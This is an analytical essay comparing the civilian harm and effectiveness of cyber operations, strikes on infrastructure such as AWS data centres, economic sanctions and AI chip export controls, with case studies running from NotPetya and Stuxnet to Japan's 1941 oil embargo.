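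In May 2017, the malicious program WannaCry, which Britain and the United States blame on North Korea, spread around the world and infected parts of England's National Health Service. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack, with no difference in deaths. This is mildly reassuring, but the study measured deaths among all patients, so an increase confined to those in hospital on the first day would be hard to see.

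### Blackouts by computer and by missile

On 23 December 2015, a cyber operation cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for one to six hours. A year later, another disabled a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Britain and the United States blame Russian military intelligence for both. No public account links a death to either blackout.

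The power came back quickly because most of the equipment that carried it was undamaged, and engineers could drive to the substations and switch the supply back on by hand. The control systems were more badly damaged, so staff ran parts of the network manually for months.

In October 2022, Russia began striking the same grid with missiles and drones. In mid-November, President Zelensky said that more than 10 million Ukrainians were without power. A second round of strikes in the spring of 2024 destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what the country had needed at its winter peak. Crews can repair a damaged line in a day or two, but replacing a large transformer takes far longer. In a tower block, a long power cut also stops the lifts, the water pumps and often the heating.

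By a rough calculation, the missile campaign caused far more disruption than the 2015 operation. An electricity customer is usually a household, so the 2015 operation affected perhaps 600,000 people. If all of them lost power for the full six hours, that would be 3.6 million person-hours without electricity. The missile campaign went on for years, and when 10 million people were cut off, it caused that much disruption in about 20 minutes.

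In 2022, a Russian military unit timed a cyber operation against Ukraine's power supply to coincide with missile strikes, then wiped computers to add to the damage, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Nobody can say how much of the resulting hardship the cyber operation caused. RUSI considers bombing the more reliable way to disable infrastructure once a war has begun, and thinks cyber operations are better for gathering intelligence and creating confusion.

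### What turned off the lights in Caracas?

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, when American forces raided the city and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", and many news reports called it a cyberattack. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said only that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects".

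The physical damage is much better documented. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at substations in Caracas. At least three had significant damage. Grid and military specialists who looked at the footage said this damage alone could explain the outages. One asked why anyone planning to shoot up a substation would also need a cyber operation.

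Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* instead presents evidence that a cyber operation helped cause the outages. The outages affected only areas where the raid took place, and the lights went off at once, without flickering. Several substations had power again within two hours, which a former air force cyber officer thought too quick for a bombed site.

Experts disagree about what a two-hour outage shows about its cause. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer with colleagues in the country, told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in a few places and after a couple of hours in others. CyberScoop's experts thought the outages of a few minutes fitted a cyber operation and the longer ones fitted physical damage. RUSI suggests another explanation, that the raid used graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines with conductive fibres. These can leave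 much of the equipment intact, so they too would allow a fairly quick recovery. The shortest outages do look more like power being switched off than physical damage, but the public evidence is too thin to tell how much of the blackout each caused.

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reported none from the strikes on the substations. Venezuelans had suffered much more from a blackout in 2019, which lasted for days in places and hit at least 18 of the country's states. Hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running, and 26 people reportedly died, including six children. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed a fire on the transmission lines from the Guri dam and years of poor maintenance.

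Axios notes that sanctions had made it harder for Venezuela to replace old equipment. The harms of sanctions and cyber operations can therefore compound, because a grid short of spare parts is easier to knock out and slower to repair. Its failures are also harder to predict, so an attacker who intends a two-hour outage in one district may cause a much longer and wider one.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is the standard example of a cyber operation that spread beyond its creators' control. It began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and destroyed data on the computers it reached. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military.

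In Ukraine, the NotPetya malware disrupted banks, hospitals, airports and government offices, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It also spread within hours to multinational companies with offices in the country. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and lorries queued outside its container terminals from New Jersey to Mumbai. The American drug company Merck lost production and borrowed doses of a cancer-preventing vaccine from a US government stockpile. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, also reported an attack.

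The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. That figure is rough, because the calculation behind it isn't public and many victims never reported their losses. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced the damage through supply chains and found that customers of the companies NotPetya hit lost about four times as much profit as the companies themselves. Customers with few other suppliers lost more. Most of the measured cost therefore came from cascading failures, at businesses whose own computers were working.

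Patients were among those affected. A hospital group in Pennsylvania postponed operations, and many other American hospitals lost a dictation service that their doctors used to write up notes. Researchers have not worked out whether anyone died as a result.

Malicious code can spread without doing much harm. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It reached about 100,000 computers but did almost no damage outside the plant, because it was designed to act only on equipment like the plant's. NotPetya had no comparable limit, so it could damage any computer it reached.

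### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud computing company, which rents storage and computing power to other organisations. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The attacks were part of Iran's retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign against it. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud before. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out the fires.

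AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a building. Each of its regions has at least three groups of data centres, called availability zones, which are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If each of three zones independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of losing two or more in the same week would be about 0.03%. But in a war the failures would not be independent, because an enemy who hits one site will probably try to hit the others. In the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes how this caused customers' standard backup plans to fail.

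Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) lost its mobile app and contact centre for about 48 hours. The bank said that its branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working throughout (ADCB, 2026). Emirates NBD reported delays to phone banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent trouble with its online and mobile services. Two payment companies, Alaan and Hubpay, also had outages that stopped users from completing transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app, was working again by Tuesday 3 March.

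The strikes probably caused most of these failures, but the link is less certain for the banks. ADCB gave no cause, and The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026) said it was unclear whether the damage at AWS was to blame. Christian nonetheless counts three of the banks among the victims. The timing and ADCB's description of the problem as a "region-wide IT disruption" support his view.

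AWS initially said that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026), but the damage lasted far longer. In April, disruption at a second zone in Bahrain took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, using backups where they had them.

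Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centers and said it had attacked the company for supporting US forces, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the strike in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If the aim was to find out what the building did, Iran can't have been sure that it was a military target. Another Iranian agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that also included offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

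RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. It suggests the strikes were mainly a message to supporters of the American military, and that Iran may also have wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. Strikes with those aims work by harming civilians, even if the official explanation is different.

### Who else is in the building?

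The American military uses AWS, including for some intelligence work with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted that work. A bank's accounts and an army's AI model can run in the same building, and an outsider can't tell which computers are doing what. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, and they can move work between buildings in different countries. The laws of war allow attacks on dual-use sites only under certain conditions, which are hard to check if the attacker doesn't know who uses the site.

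The customers best able to escape the damage are often the ones the attacker cares about. An army or a large AI company can keep copies of its models and data abroad and pay for spare computers there. A small business may have only one copy of its records. The law requires some banks, hospitals and public bodies to keep their data inside the country, so, as Christian points out, they had to wait for the local sites to recover. The strikes may therefore have done little harm to the American military while permanently damaging companies unconnected to it.

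The harm from attacking an AI project would depend heavily on what the data centre was doing. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for months, often at a purpose-built site, and disabling such a site might affect few outsiders. Running a finished model for users is more like ordinary cloud business, and the chips may be in the same building as payroll systems and medical records. Developers can also switch chips between training and serving users, so a site that looks like a pure training centre one month may be serving the public the next.

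A cyber operation could in principle be much more selective than a drone, ruining one customer's project and leaving the rest of the building untouched. But it could also cause much more widespread harm. Chan observes that earlier software failures at AWS caused outages around the world, whereas the drone damage stayed mostly local. An operation that damaged software shared by all of AWS's sites could affect hospitals and banks on other continents, as NotPetya did.

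### Why are so few deaths on record?

Blackouts caused by cyberattacks have few recorded deaths mainly because power is easy to restore, though some hospital deaths probably go uncounted because measurement is poor. Restraint by attackers seems to be a less important reason for the low count.

An accidental blackout in August 2003 left New York City without power for about a day, and it gives some idea of the harm to expect. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that about 90 more people died than usual, most of them from illness. About 8 million people were affected, so that is roughly one death for every 2 million person-hours without power. At that rate, the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 would have killed at most two people, too few for any study to detect. The comparison is crude, since New York was hot and Ukraine was cold. The true number may well be lower, because the first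 few hours of a blackout, when batteries still have some charge, are probably the safest.

Hospital deaths are harder to rule out. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) described the evidence on how these attacks affect health care as limited, even though criminals had hit more than 370 American health care organisations in six years. Hospitals have good reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, and Michigan Public (2023) describes victims as extremely hesitant to come forward. NBC News could find only one named person in the United States whose death had been publicly blamed on ransomware, a baby in Alabama (*Cyberattacks against U.S. hospitals mean higher mortality rates, study finds*, undated). The Medicare study suggests there were dozens of others. A London hospital trust took a year to confirm that a delayed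 blood test during a 2024 attack had contributed to a patient's death. Deaths from a secret state operation would be even harder to trace.

The limits built into Stuxnet suggest that some governments do show restraint. But the security company Dragos concluded that the attackers behind the 2016 operation in Kyiv probably meant to cause lasting physical damage and failed. NotPetya's creators accepted, or did not foresee, losses in dozens of countries. In these cases, luck and competent engineers protected civilians at least as much as the attackers' restraint did.

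Recovery from future attacks may be slower. Ukraine's engineers could restore power by hand in 2015 because their grid still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. A country with a more automated grid might take longer, and one that sanctions had cut off from spare parts could take longer still.

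## How often do these tools change what a government does?

Sanctions can kill people even when they fail, so the case for them depends on how often they work. The usual estimate of their success rate is about a third, but a stricter count of many of the same cases gives a rate below 5%. Cyber operations have won concessions even more rarely. They and export controls can still slow a rival down without changing its policy.

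### A third of the time, or one time in twenty?

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) counted sanctions as successful in 70 of 204 cases (34%) from 1914 to 2000. They drew the cases from 174 episodes, splitting some by target, aim or phase. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then called it a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A partly achieved aim (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) therefore counts as a success, but a fully achieved aim (4) with a minor contribution (2) does not.

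In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, that six were trade disputes, and that three could not be settled on the available evidence.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The original study credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration instead. The study also counted India's economic pressure on Hyderabad in 1948 as a success, but that pressure ended when Indian troops conquered the state in four days.

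Whether other cases count as successes depends on how credit is divided. Pape credits sanctions only if there is no more credible explanation, and he attributes a concession made soon after a military threat to the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise. In Rhodesia, white rule ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions and a growing guerrilla war. Pape credits the guerrillas, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues require only that sanctions made a real contribution. Pape also attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, although many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound.

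Pape re-examined the claimed successes but not the failures, so his review could only lower the count of successes. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, debated the findings with him in print, and *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* continued the argument. Pape's figure seems the better guide for a government that means to rely on sanctions alone. The figure of one third suits a government that will also use diplomacy and perhaps force, though some of the successes it includes would probably have happened without sanctions.

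Both counts mainly measure compellence, which is harder than deterrence. If sanctions deter a government from invading its neighbour, there is no case to count. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that imposing sanctions on one side in a military conflict modestly deterred that country, and others in a similar position, from new conflicts over the next five years.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

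The record may also look worse than it is because of a selection effect. A government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to give in as soon as it hears the threat. The sanctions are then never imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out the success. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage.

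Suppose a government threatens sanctions against 100 countries. Forty would give in rather than endure sanctions, and the other sixty would endure any sanctions. Of the forty, thirty give in at once and ten hold out, hoping the threat is a bluff. The government then imposes sanctions on all seventy that held out, and those ten give in.

| | Countries | Concessions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
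| Gave in to the threat | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Held out and suffered sanctions | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| All threats | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The policy as a whole worked 40% of the time, although the sanctions that were actually imposed failed six times out of seven. The thirty countries that gave in to the threat alone did so because they believed it was real. Imposing sanctions on the sixty countries that never give in helps sustain that belief, so the harm to their civilians also counts against the successful threats.

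*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate is 27% if only full or partial surrender counts as success and every unknown outcome counts as a failure. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are left out. Nearly half the cases are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

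On the broader definition, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage. Threats that governments never carried out succeeded about 46% of the time, compared with 37% for sanctions they imposed. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is far smaller than in the example above. The selection effect makes sanctions look somewhat less effective than they are, but their record is still poor after allowing for it.

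It is also unclear why threats of sanctions work. They often do, but nobody can say with much confidence which ones will. If the two sides are bargaining, threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the threatening government little, because the target will then expect it to follow through. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) tested this and several related predictions and found no support for them. Threatening governments and their targets seemed to take very little notice of each other.

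### Cyber operations and concessions

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness have compiled the best-known record of cyber operations between rival states. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) report 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 11 (4%) appear to have produced even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacker also used other tools, such as negotiations, economic sanctions or military threats. Most were long American campaigns against foreign spying, usually by China or Russia.

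*Cyber Strategy*, an earlier book by all three researchers, gave a concession rate of 5.7% for 192 episodes. Newsome (2018) called the figure misleading in a review, because most of these operations were never meant to make anyone concede. This is a good objection, since 148 of the 272 operations were espionage, which is meant to go unnoticed. Yet even if all 11 concessions came from the other 124 operations, the rate among those would be only 9%.

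Newsome also questions how the book classifies some cases. In 2014 hackers damaged Sony Pictures' network, leaked the company's files and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Cinemas dropped the film, and Sony cancelled its release, then put the film out online. The book counts this as a failure because North Korea didn't get what it wanted, but the attack did change what Sony did. Secret concessions to secret threats would also be missing from the data.

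Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of 1,841 cyber attacks with that of 26,289 physical operations in Ukraine, mostly between 2014 and 2016. If the cyber attacks had coerced the other side, its violence should have fallen soon after a burst of them, but the study found no discernible change. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. In Ukraine, the two sides' hackers did not even seem to respond to each other.

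Most of these attacks were minor, such as taking a website offline temporarily, so the study is weak evidence about larger operations. But the reasons Kostyuk and Zhukov give for the failure also apply to larger operations. An anonymous attacker cannot credibly promise relief, and victims who can repair the damage quickly have little reason to make concessions. Preparation may also take so long that the attack comes at the wrong moment.

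Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a tougher test of cyber operations. A Carnegie Endowment study concluded that disruptive and destructive cyber operations may have modestly helped the initial assault but did negligible damage to Ukrainian targets afterwards. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) places this in a wider pattern of states mostly using cyber operations separately from conventional warfare.

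AI could change this. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) accept that cyber operations alone have not coerced states so far, and blame the limits of human teams. They argue that AI will let attackers do new damage faster than defenders can repair the old, so that a series of short outages would amount to a permanent one. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security, which is a reason for some caution. They answer the point about quick repairs, provided that AI doesn't speed up repairs as much as attacks, but they don't answer the point about anonymity.

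### What Stuxnet delayed

Stuxnet, the most famous destructive cyber operation, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It could delay Iran's enrichment work, but it was never likely to persuade Iran of anything, because whoever launched it did so in secret and made no demand.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought Stuxnet could have been the cause (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). President Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

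Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from two years to no time at all. Ralph Langner, a German consultant who was among the first to analyse Stuxnet, said in 2010 that Iran would need two years to recover, according to Katz in *Stuxnet virus set back Iran's nuclear program by 2 years*. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that there was no setback. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she relied on international inspectors' data, which showed the targeted plant's performance improving every year, including the period of the attack. She concluded that Stuxnet had helped Iran on balance if it wanted a bomb.

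The disagreement is partly about whether to compare Iran's output with its earlier level or with what it would have been without the attack. Suppose a plant produces 60 kilograms of enriched uranium a month and would have reached 100 a year later, but sabotage holds it to 80. Its output has still risen, though the programme is behind schedule. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. A later report from Albright's institute, quoted by the Iran Times, found that the attack delayed work at Natanz in 2010 and slowed the plant's expansion, but did not stop Iran from adding to its stock of low-enriched uranium. This middle position fits the evidence best, and suggests a delay of months, perhaps as much as a year.

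Iran first accepted strict limits on enrichment in the nuclear agreement of 2015, in return for relief from sanctions. Sabotage had only delayed its nuclear programme, whereas the agreement reversed part of it. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement and started to reimpose its sanctions.

### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are also meant to delay China's development of advanced AI, especially military AI, by denying it the computing power it needs. Pape calls this kind of measure a strategic embargo and does not count it as a sanction, so the success rates above are a poor guide to whether the controls work. The controls' success depends on how much computing power China has lost and how much that loss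 has slowed its AI development.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own, so the five-to-one ratio is rough.

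In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese AI models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

These two findings are compatible. In recent years, leading developers have trained their best models with four to five times as much computing power each year as the year before. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be about a year behind, other things being equal. Chinese developers can recover some of that year by using more efficient methods and learning from published American research.

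DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, shows how developers can adapt to the rules and still be constrained by them. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed these chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and the United States did not restrict them until October 2023. But when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said the model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it had been trained with less computing power.

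Smuggling has offset part of the shortage. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, which is often legal.

Domestic chips have helped as well, but in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions a year, most of them more powerful. Domestic production may matter more later, because the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who can't easily buy from Nvidia. China has also retaliated against the controls.

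It is hard to say how much of the seven-month gap is due to the controls, because American companies were ahead before 2022 and have more money to spend. Washington has also kept changing the rules. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then agreed in July to let them resume. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case approval of the much stronger H200. The evidence so far therefore comes from a leaky and inconsistent embargo, which has probably delayed China by some months. A stricter one might delay it longer. Either way, chip controls seem much less dangerous to civilians than a ban on oil exports, since a country short of AI chips can still buy medicine.

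### Modest and major demands

Sanctions work best against friendly countries and when the sanctioning government demands little. The table gives success rates from Hufbauer and colleagues, grouped by what the sanctioning government wanted and by the two countries' prior relations.

| Aim of the sanctions | All cases | Friendly relations | Hostile relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 51% | 50% | 13% |
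| Change of regime | 31% | 46% | 15% |
| Weakening the target's military | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Other major change of policy | 30% | 56% | 0% |
| All aims, including stopping minor military adventures | 34% | 46% | 19% |

The 40% success rate for weakening a hostile country's military comes largely from the two world wars, so it is less encouraging for export controls than it looks. Across all aims, sanctions had some success in nine cases against hostile countries, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. That leaves two successes without force in roughly 47 cases, or about 4%, close to Pape's figure.

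Asking a rival power to give up its most advanced AI work would be a major demand, and if relations were hostile, it would fall in the group of cases where sanctions never succeeded. The target's form of government may matter too. Sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% against autocracies, but Hufbauer and colleagues found only modest support for this difference after controlling for other factors.

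In data collected by Morgan and colleagues, sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when several countries imposed them together, compared with 31% when a single country did. Promising to lift sanctions can also help. Hufbauer and colleagues point to Libya, where such a promise helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi to give up his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Libya is perhaps the most hopeful precedent for reversing a dangerous technical project, though it was a small country whose nuclear programme had not got very far.

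Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3% of its national income compared with 1.6% for failures, and lasted 4.4 years instead of 8.4. Part of the difference in length is because governments lift sanctions that have worked and leave the others in place. But the estimated effect of economic sanctions on infant deaths grows over the same years, so the sanctions least likely to achieve anything may also do the most harm.

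Cyber operations and chip controls are better suited to delay than to reversal, and a delay only helps if governments act during it. Those that want to restrain AI might use the time to negotiate limits or make their own systems safer. Seven months would be short for either. Negotiators took about 20 months to turn the interim nuclear agreement with Iran into a full one.

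## Can sanctions lead to war?

Some governments respond to sanctions by going to war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor little more than four months after the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off most of its oil. Such wars are rare compared with the hundreds of sanctions on record, and the dispute behind the sanctions may be their real cause. But any plan to sanction a major power has to allow for the possibility of war.

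### How sanctions can start a war

A government whose fuel or foreign currency is running out may decide to fight while it still can. Suppose it values winning a war at 100 units and expects any war to do it 50 units of damage. It puts its chance of winning at 40% today but only 10% in two years, when its fuel will be nearly gone. To get the sanctions lifted, it would have to give up territory it values at 30 units.

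| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 × 100 − 50 = −10 |
| Fight in two years | 0.1 × 100 − 50 = −40 |
| Give in | −30 |

The government goes to war even though it will probably lose, because its other options look worse. A smaller demand could prevent the war, since giving in would be the best choice if it meant losing only 5 units. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the historian Nicholas Mulder called this sense that time is running out "temporal claustrophobia".

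Governments may also see sanctions as preparation for an attack. In November 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. According to Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022), German officials suspected that the sanctions were a "trial mobilization" for a future conflict with Germany. The Nazi government's Four-Year Plan of 1936 then made "blockade resilience" one of its main aims, and Germany was to become independent in fuel within 18 months. Germany never had enough oil or grain of its own, so the government came to seek resilience through conquest. In August 1939 Hitler told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again. He had wanted land in the east long before 1935, so the sanctions on Italy can't have given him the idea, but they probably made him hurry.

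A third danger is retaliation in kind. If one country withholds chips and the other responds by withholding metals, each may eventually cut off something the other can't do without. Even if neither wants a war, every round gives them another grievance and makes it harder to back down.

Finally, sanctions can make war more likely by reducing trade, because countries that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates this effect for Russia and Ukraine with a model of trade, diplomacy and war. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine moved much of its trade away from Russia. In the model, this reduced the damage that a war would do to Ukraine's economy but made war more likely. The result depends on leaders giving real weight to lost trade, which is doubtful for Vladimir Putin, who invaded in 2022 despite repeated threats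 of sanctions.

### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and relied on American supplies to keep fighting. It imported about 90% of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States (Record, 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*). Starting in 1940, the United States stopped selling it aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper, one after another. Japan carried on, and in late July 1941 its troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

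President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese companies then needed an export licence to buy American oil and a permit to release the dollars to pay for it. Roosevelt seems to have intended to let some oil through. He described the system as a noose around Japan's neck that he would "jerk now and then". But officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused to release the dollars, and the British and Dutch governments also froze Japan's assets. By Mulder's figures, Japan lost 90% of its foreign oil supply and 70% of its trade revenue in less than two weeks.

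Edward Miller argues in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that the freeze hurt Japan more than the oil embargo did. Spinetta's review (2009) explains that the freeze stopped Japan from buying strategic goods in any country that sold for dollars, while an embargo on oil alone would have left it free to buy elsewhere. According to *The Financial Freeze* (2026), a Friar Musings blog post on the book, Japanese companies held American licences for about 29 million barrels of crude oil and gasoline by June 1941. Together with existing reserves, that would have met all of Japan's needs until the end of 1943, but the companies could not use the licences without dollars.

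Japan's remaining oil stock would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major war. The navy alone was burning 400 tons of fuel oil an hour, or about 3.5 million tons a year. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, expected liquid fuel to run out by the following June or July even with strict civilian rationing. Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, thought there was enough for the fleet to fight for a year and a half. They were evidently assuming different rates of use, but by any of these estimates Japan had to decide soon.

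Japan did not have to choose war. Nagano told the emperor that if Japan was going to fight, it should do so as soon as possible. But he doubted that it could win a sweeping victory, and he recommended leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States, according to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history. The prime minister, Prince Konoye, also wanted a settlement.

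The obstacle was the American demand that Japan withdraw from both Indochina and China. On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to keep negotiating while preparing for war by the end of October. In mid-October Konoye pleaded with the war minister, General Tojo, to give way on China for a time. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo succeeded him. At the end of November, Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on without either trade or war. Tojo replied that this would mean "gradual impoverishment", and the next day the government decided to attack.

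Japanese planners also thought that by March 1942 the growing American navy and reinforcements in the Philippines would make their plan extremely dangerous, if not impossible. They would therefore have felt some pressure to attack early even if Japan had not been running out of oil.

### Was war coming anyway?

Record thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, because of Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Hitler. Japan had begun to prepare before the freeze. Three divisions started training for the tropics in December 1940, and Admiral Yamamoto was working on an attack on Pearl Harbor from January 1941. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved to move south even at the risk of war with Britain and America.

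There is also good evidence that the sanctions contributed to the war. Japan's army and navy did not agree on a strategy for fighting all the Western powers until mid-August, after the freeze. Admiral Stark, the American naval chief, had advised against the freeze. He doubted that Japan would attack anyone else while the war between Germany and Russia was undecided, unless the United States embargoed its oil. Record himself says that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan".

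Japan might have gone after the Dutch oilfields without fighting the United States. Morton thinks attacking the United States at all was perhaps Japan's main mistake. In a Gallup poll published in February 1941, only 39% of Americans were willing to risk war to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore. But Japan's leaders were convinced the United States would fight if they moved south, and they did not want to leave American forces in the Philippines beside their supply route.

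Japan would probably have tried to take South-East Asia sooner or later, and the embargo probably explains why it did so in December 1941. A delay could have mattered a great deal, because some Japanese leaders were already worried that Germany's advance into Russia was slowing, and by the spring of 1942 they might have been much less keen to join the losing side.

Historians also disagree about whether Washington meant to cut off Japan's oil completely. Miller blames officials who went beyond Roosevelt's instructions. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy dating from the years after the First World War. Roosevelt's part is hard to excuse as an accident, because he learned that the oil had stopped and did not restart it. He had predicted in 1940 that cutting off Japan's oil would make it attack the Dutch East Indies.

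Others were more confident, including Acheson, who said that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on America to end in anything but disaster. Oil sanctions had also helped keep Franco's Spain out of the war the year before. But Spain was a poor guide to how Japan would respond, because Franco had no navy capable of seizing an oilfield.

Miller thinks American leaders would have chosen differently if they had studied what the freeze would do to ordinary Japanese people. Friar Musings disagrees, because the State Department and the Treasury already knew about conditions in Japan. That objection seems right. American leaders' worst mistake was misjudging how Japan's government would react.

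### Do sanctions make armed conflict more likely?

Japan is only one case, and it is famous because it went so badly. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, looked for a general pattern. They found that military force was significantly more likely after sanctions, especially when a democracy had imposed them. This contradicts one theory, which holds that sanctions prevent fighting because a government shows it is serious by accepting losses of its own to punish a rival.

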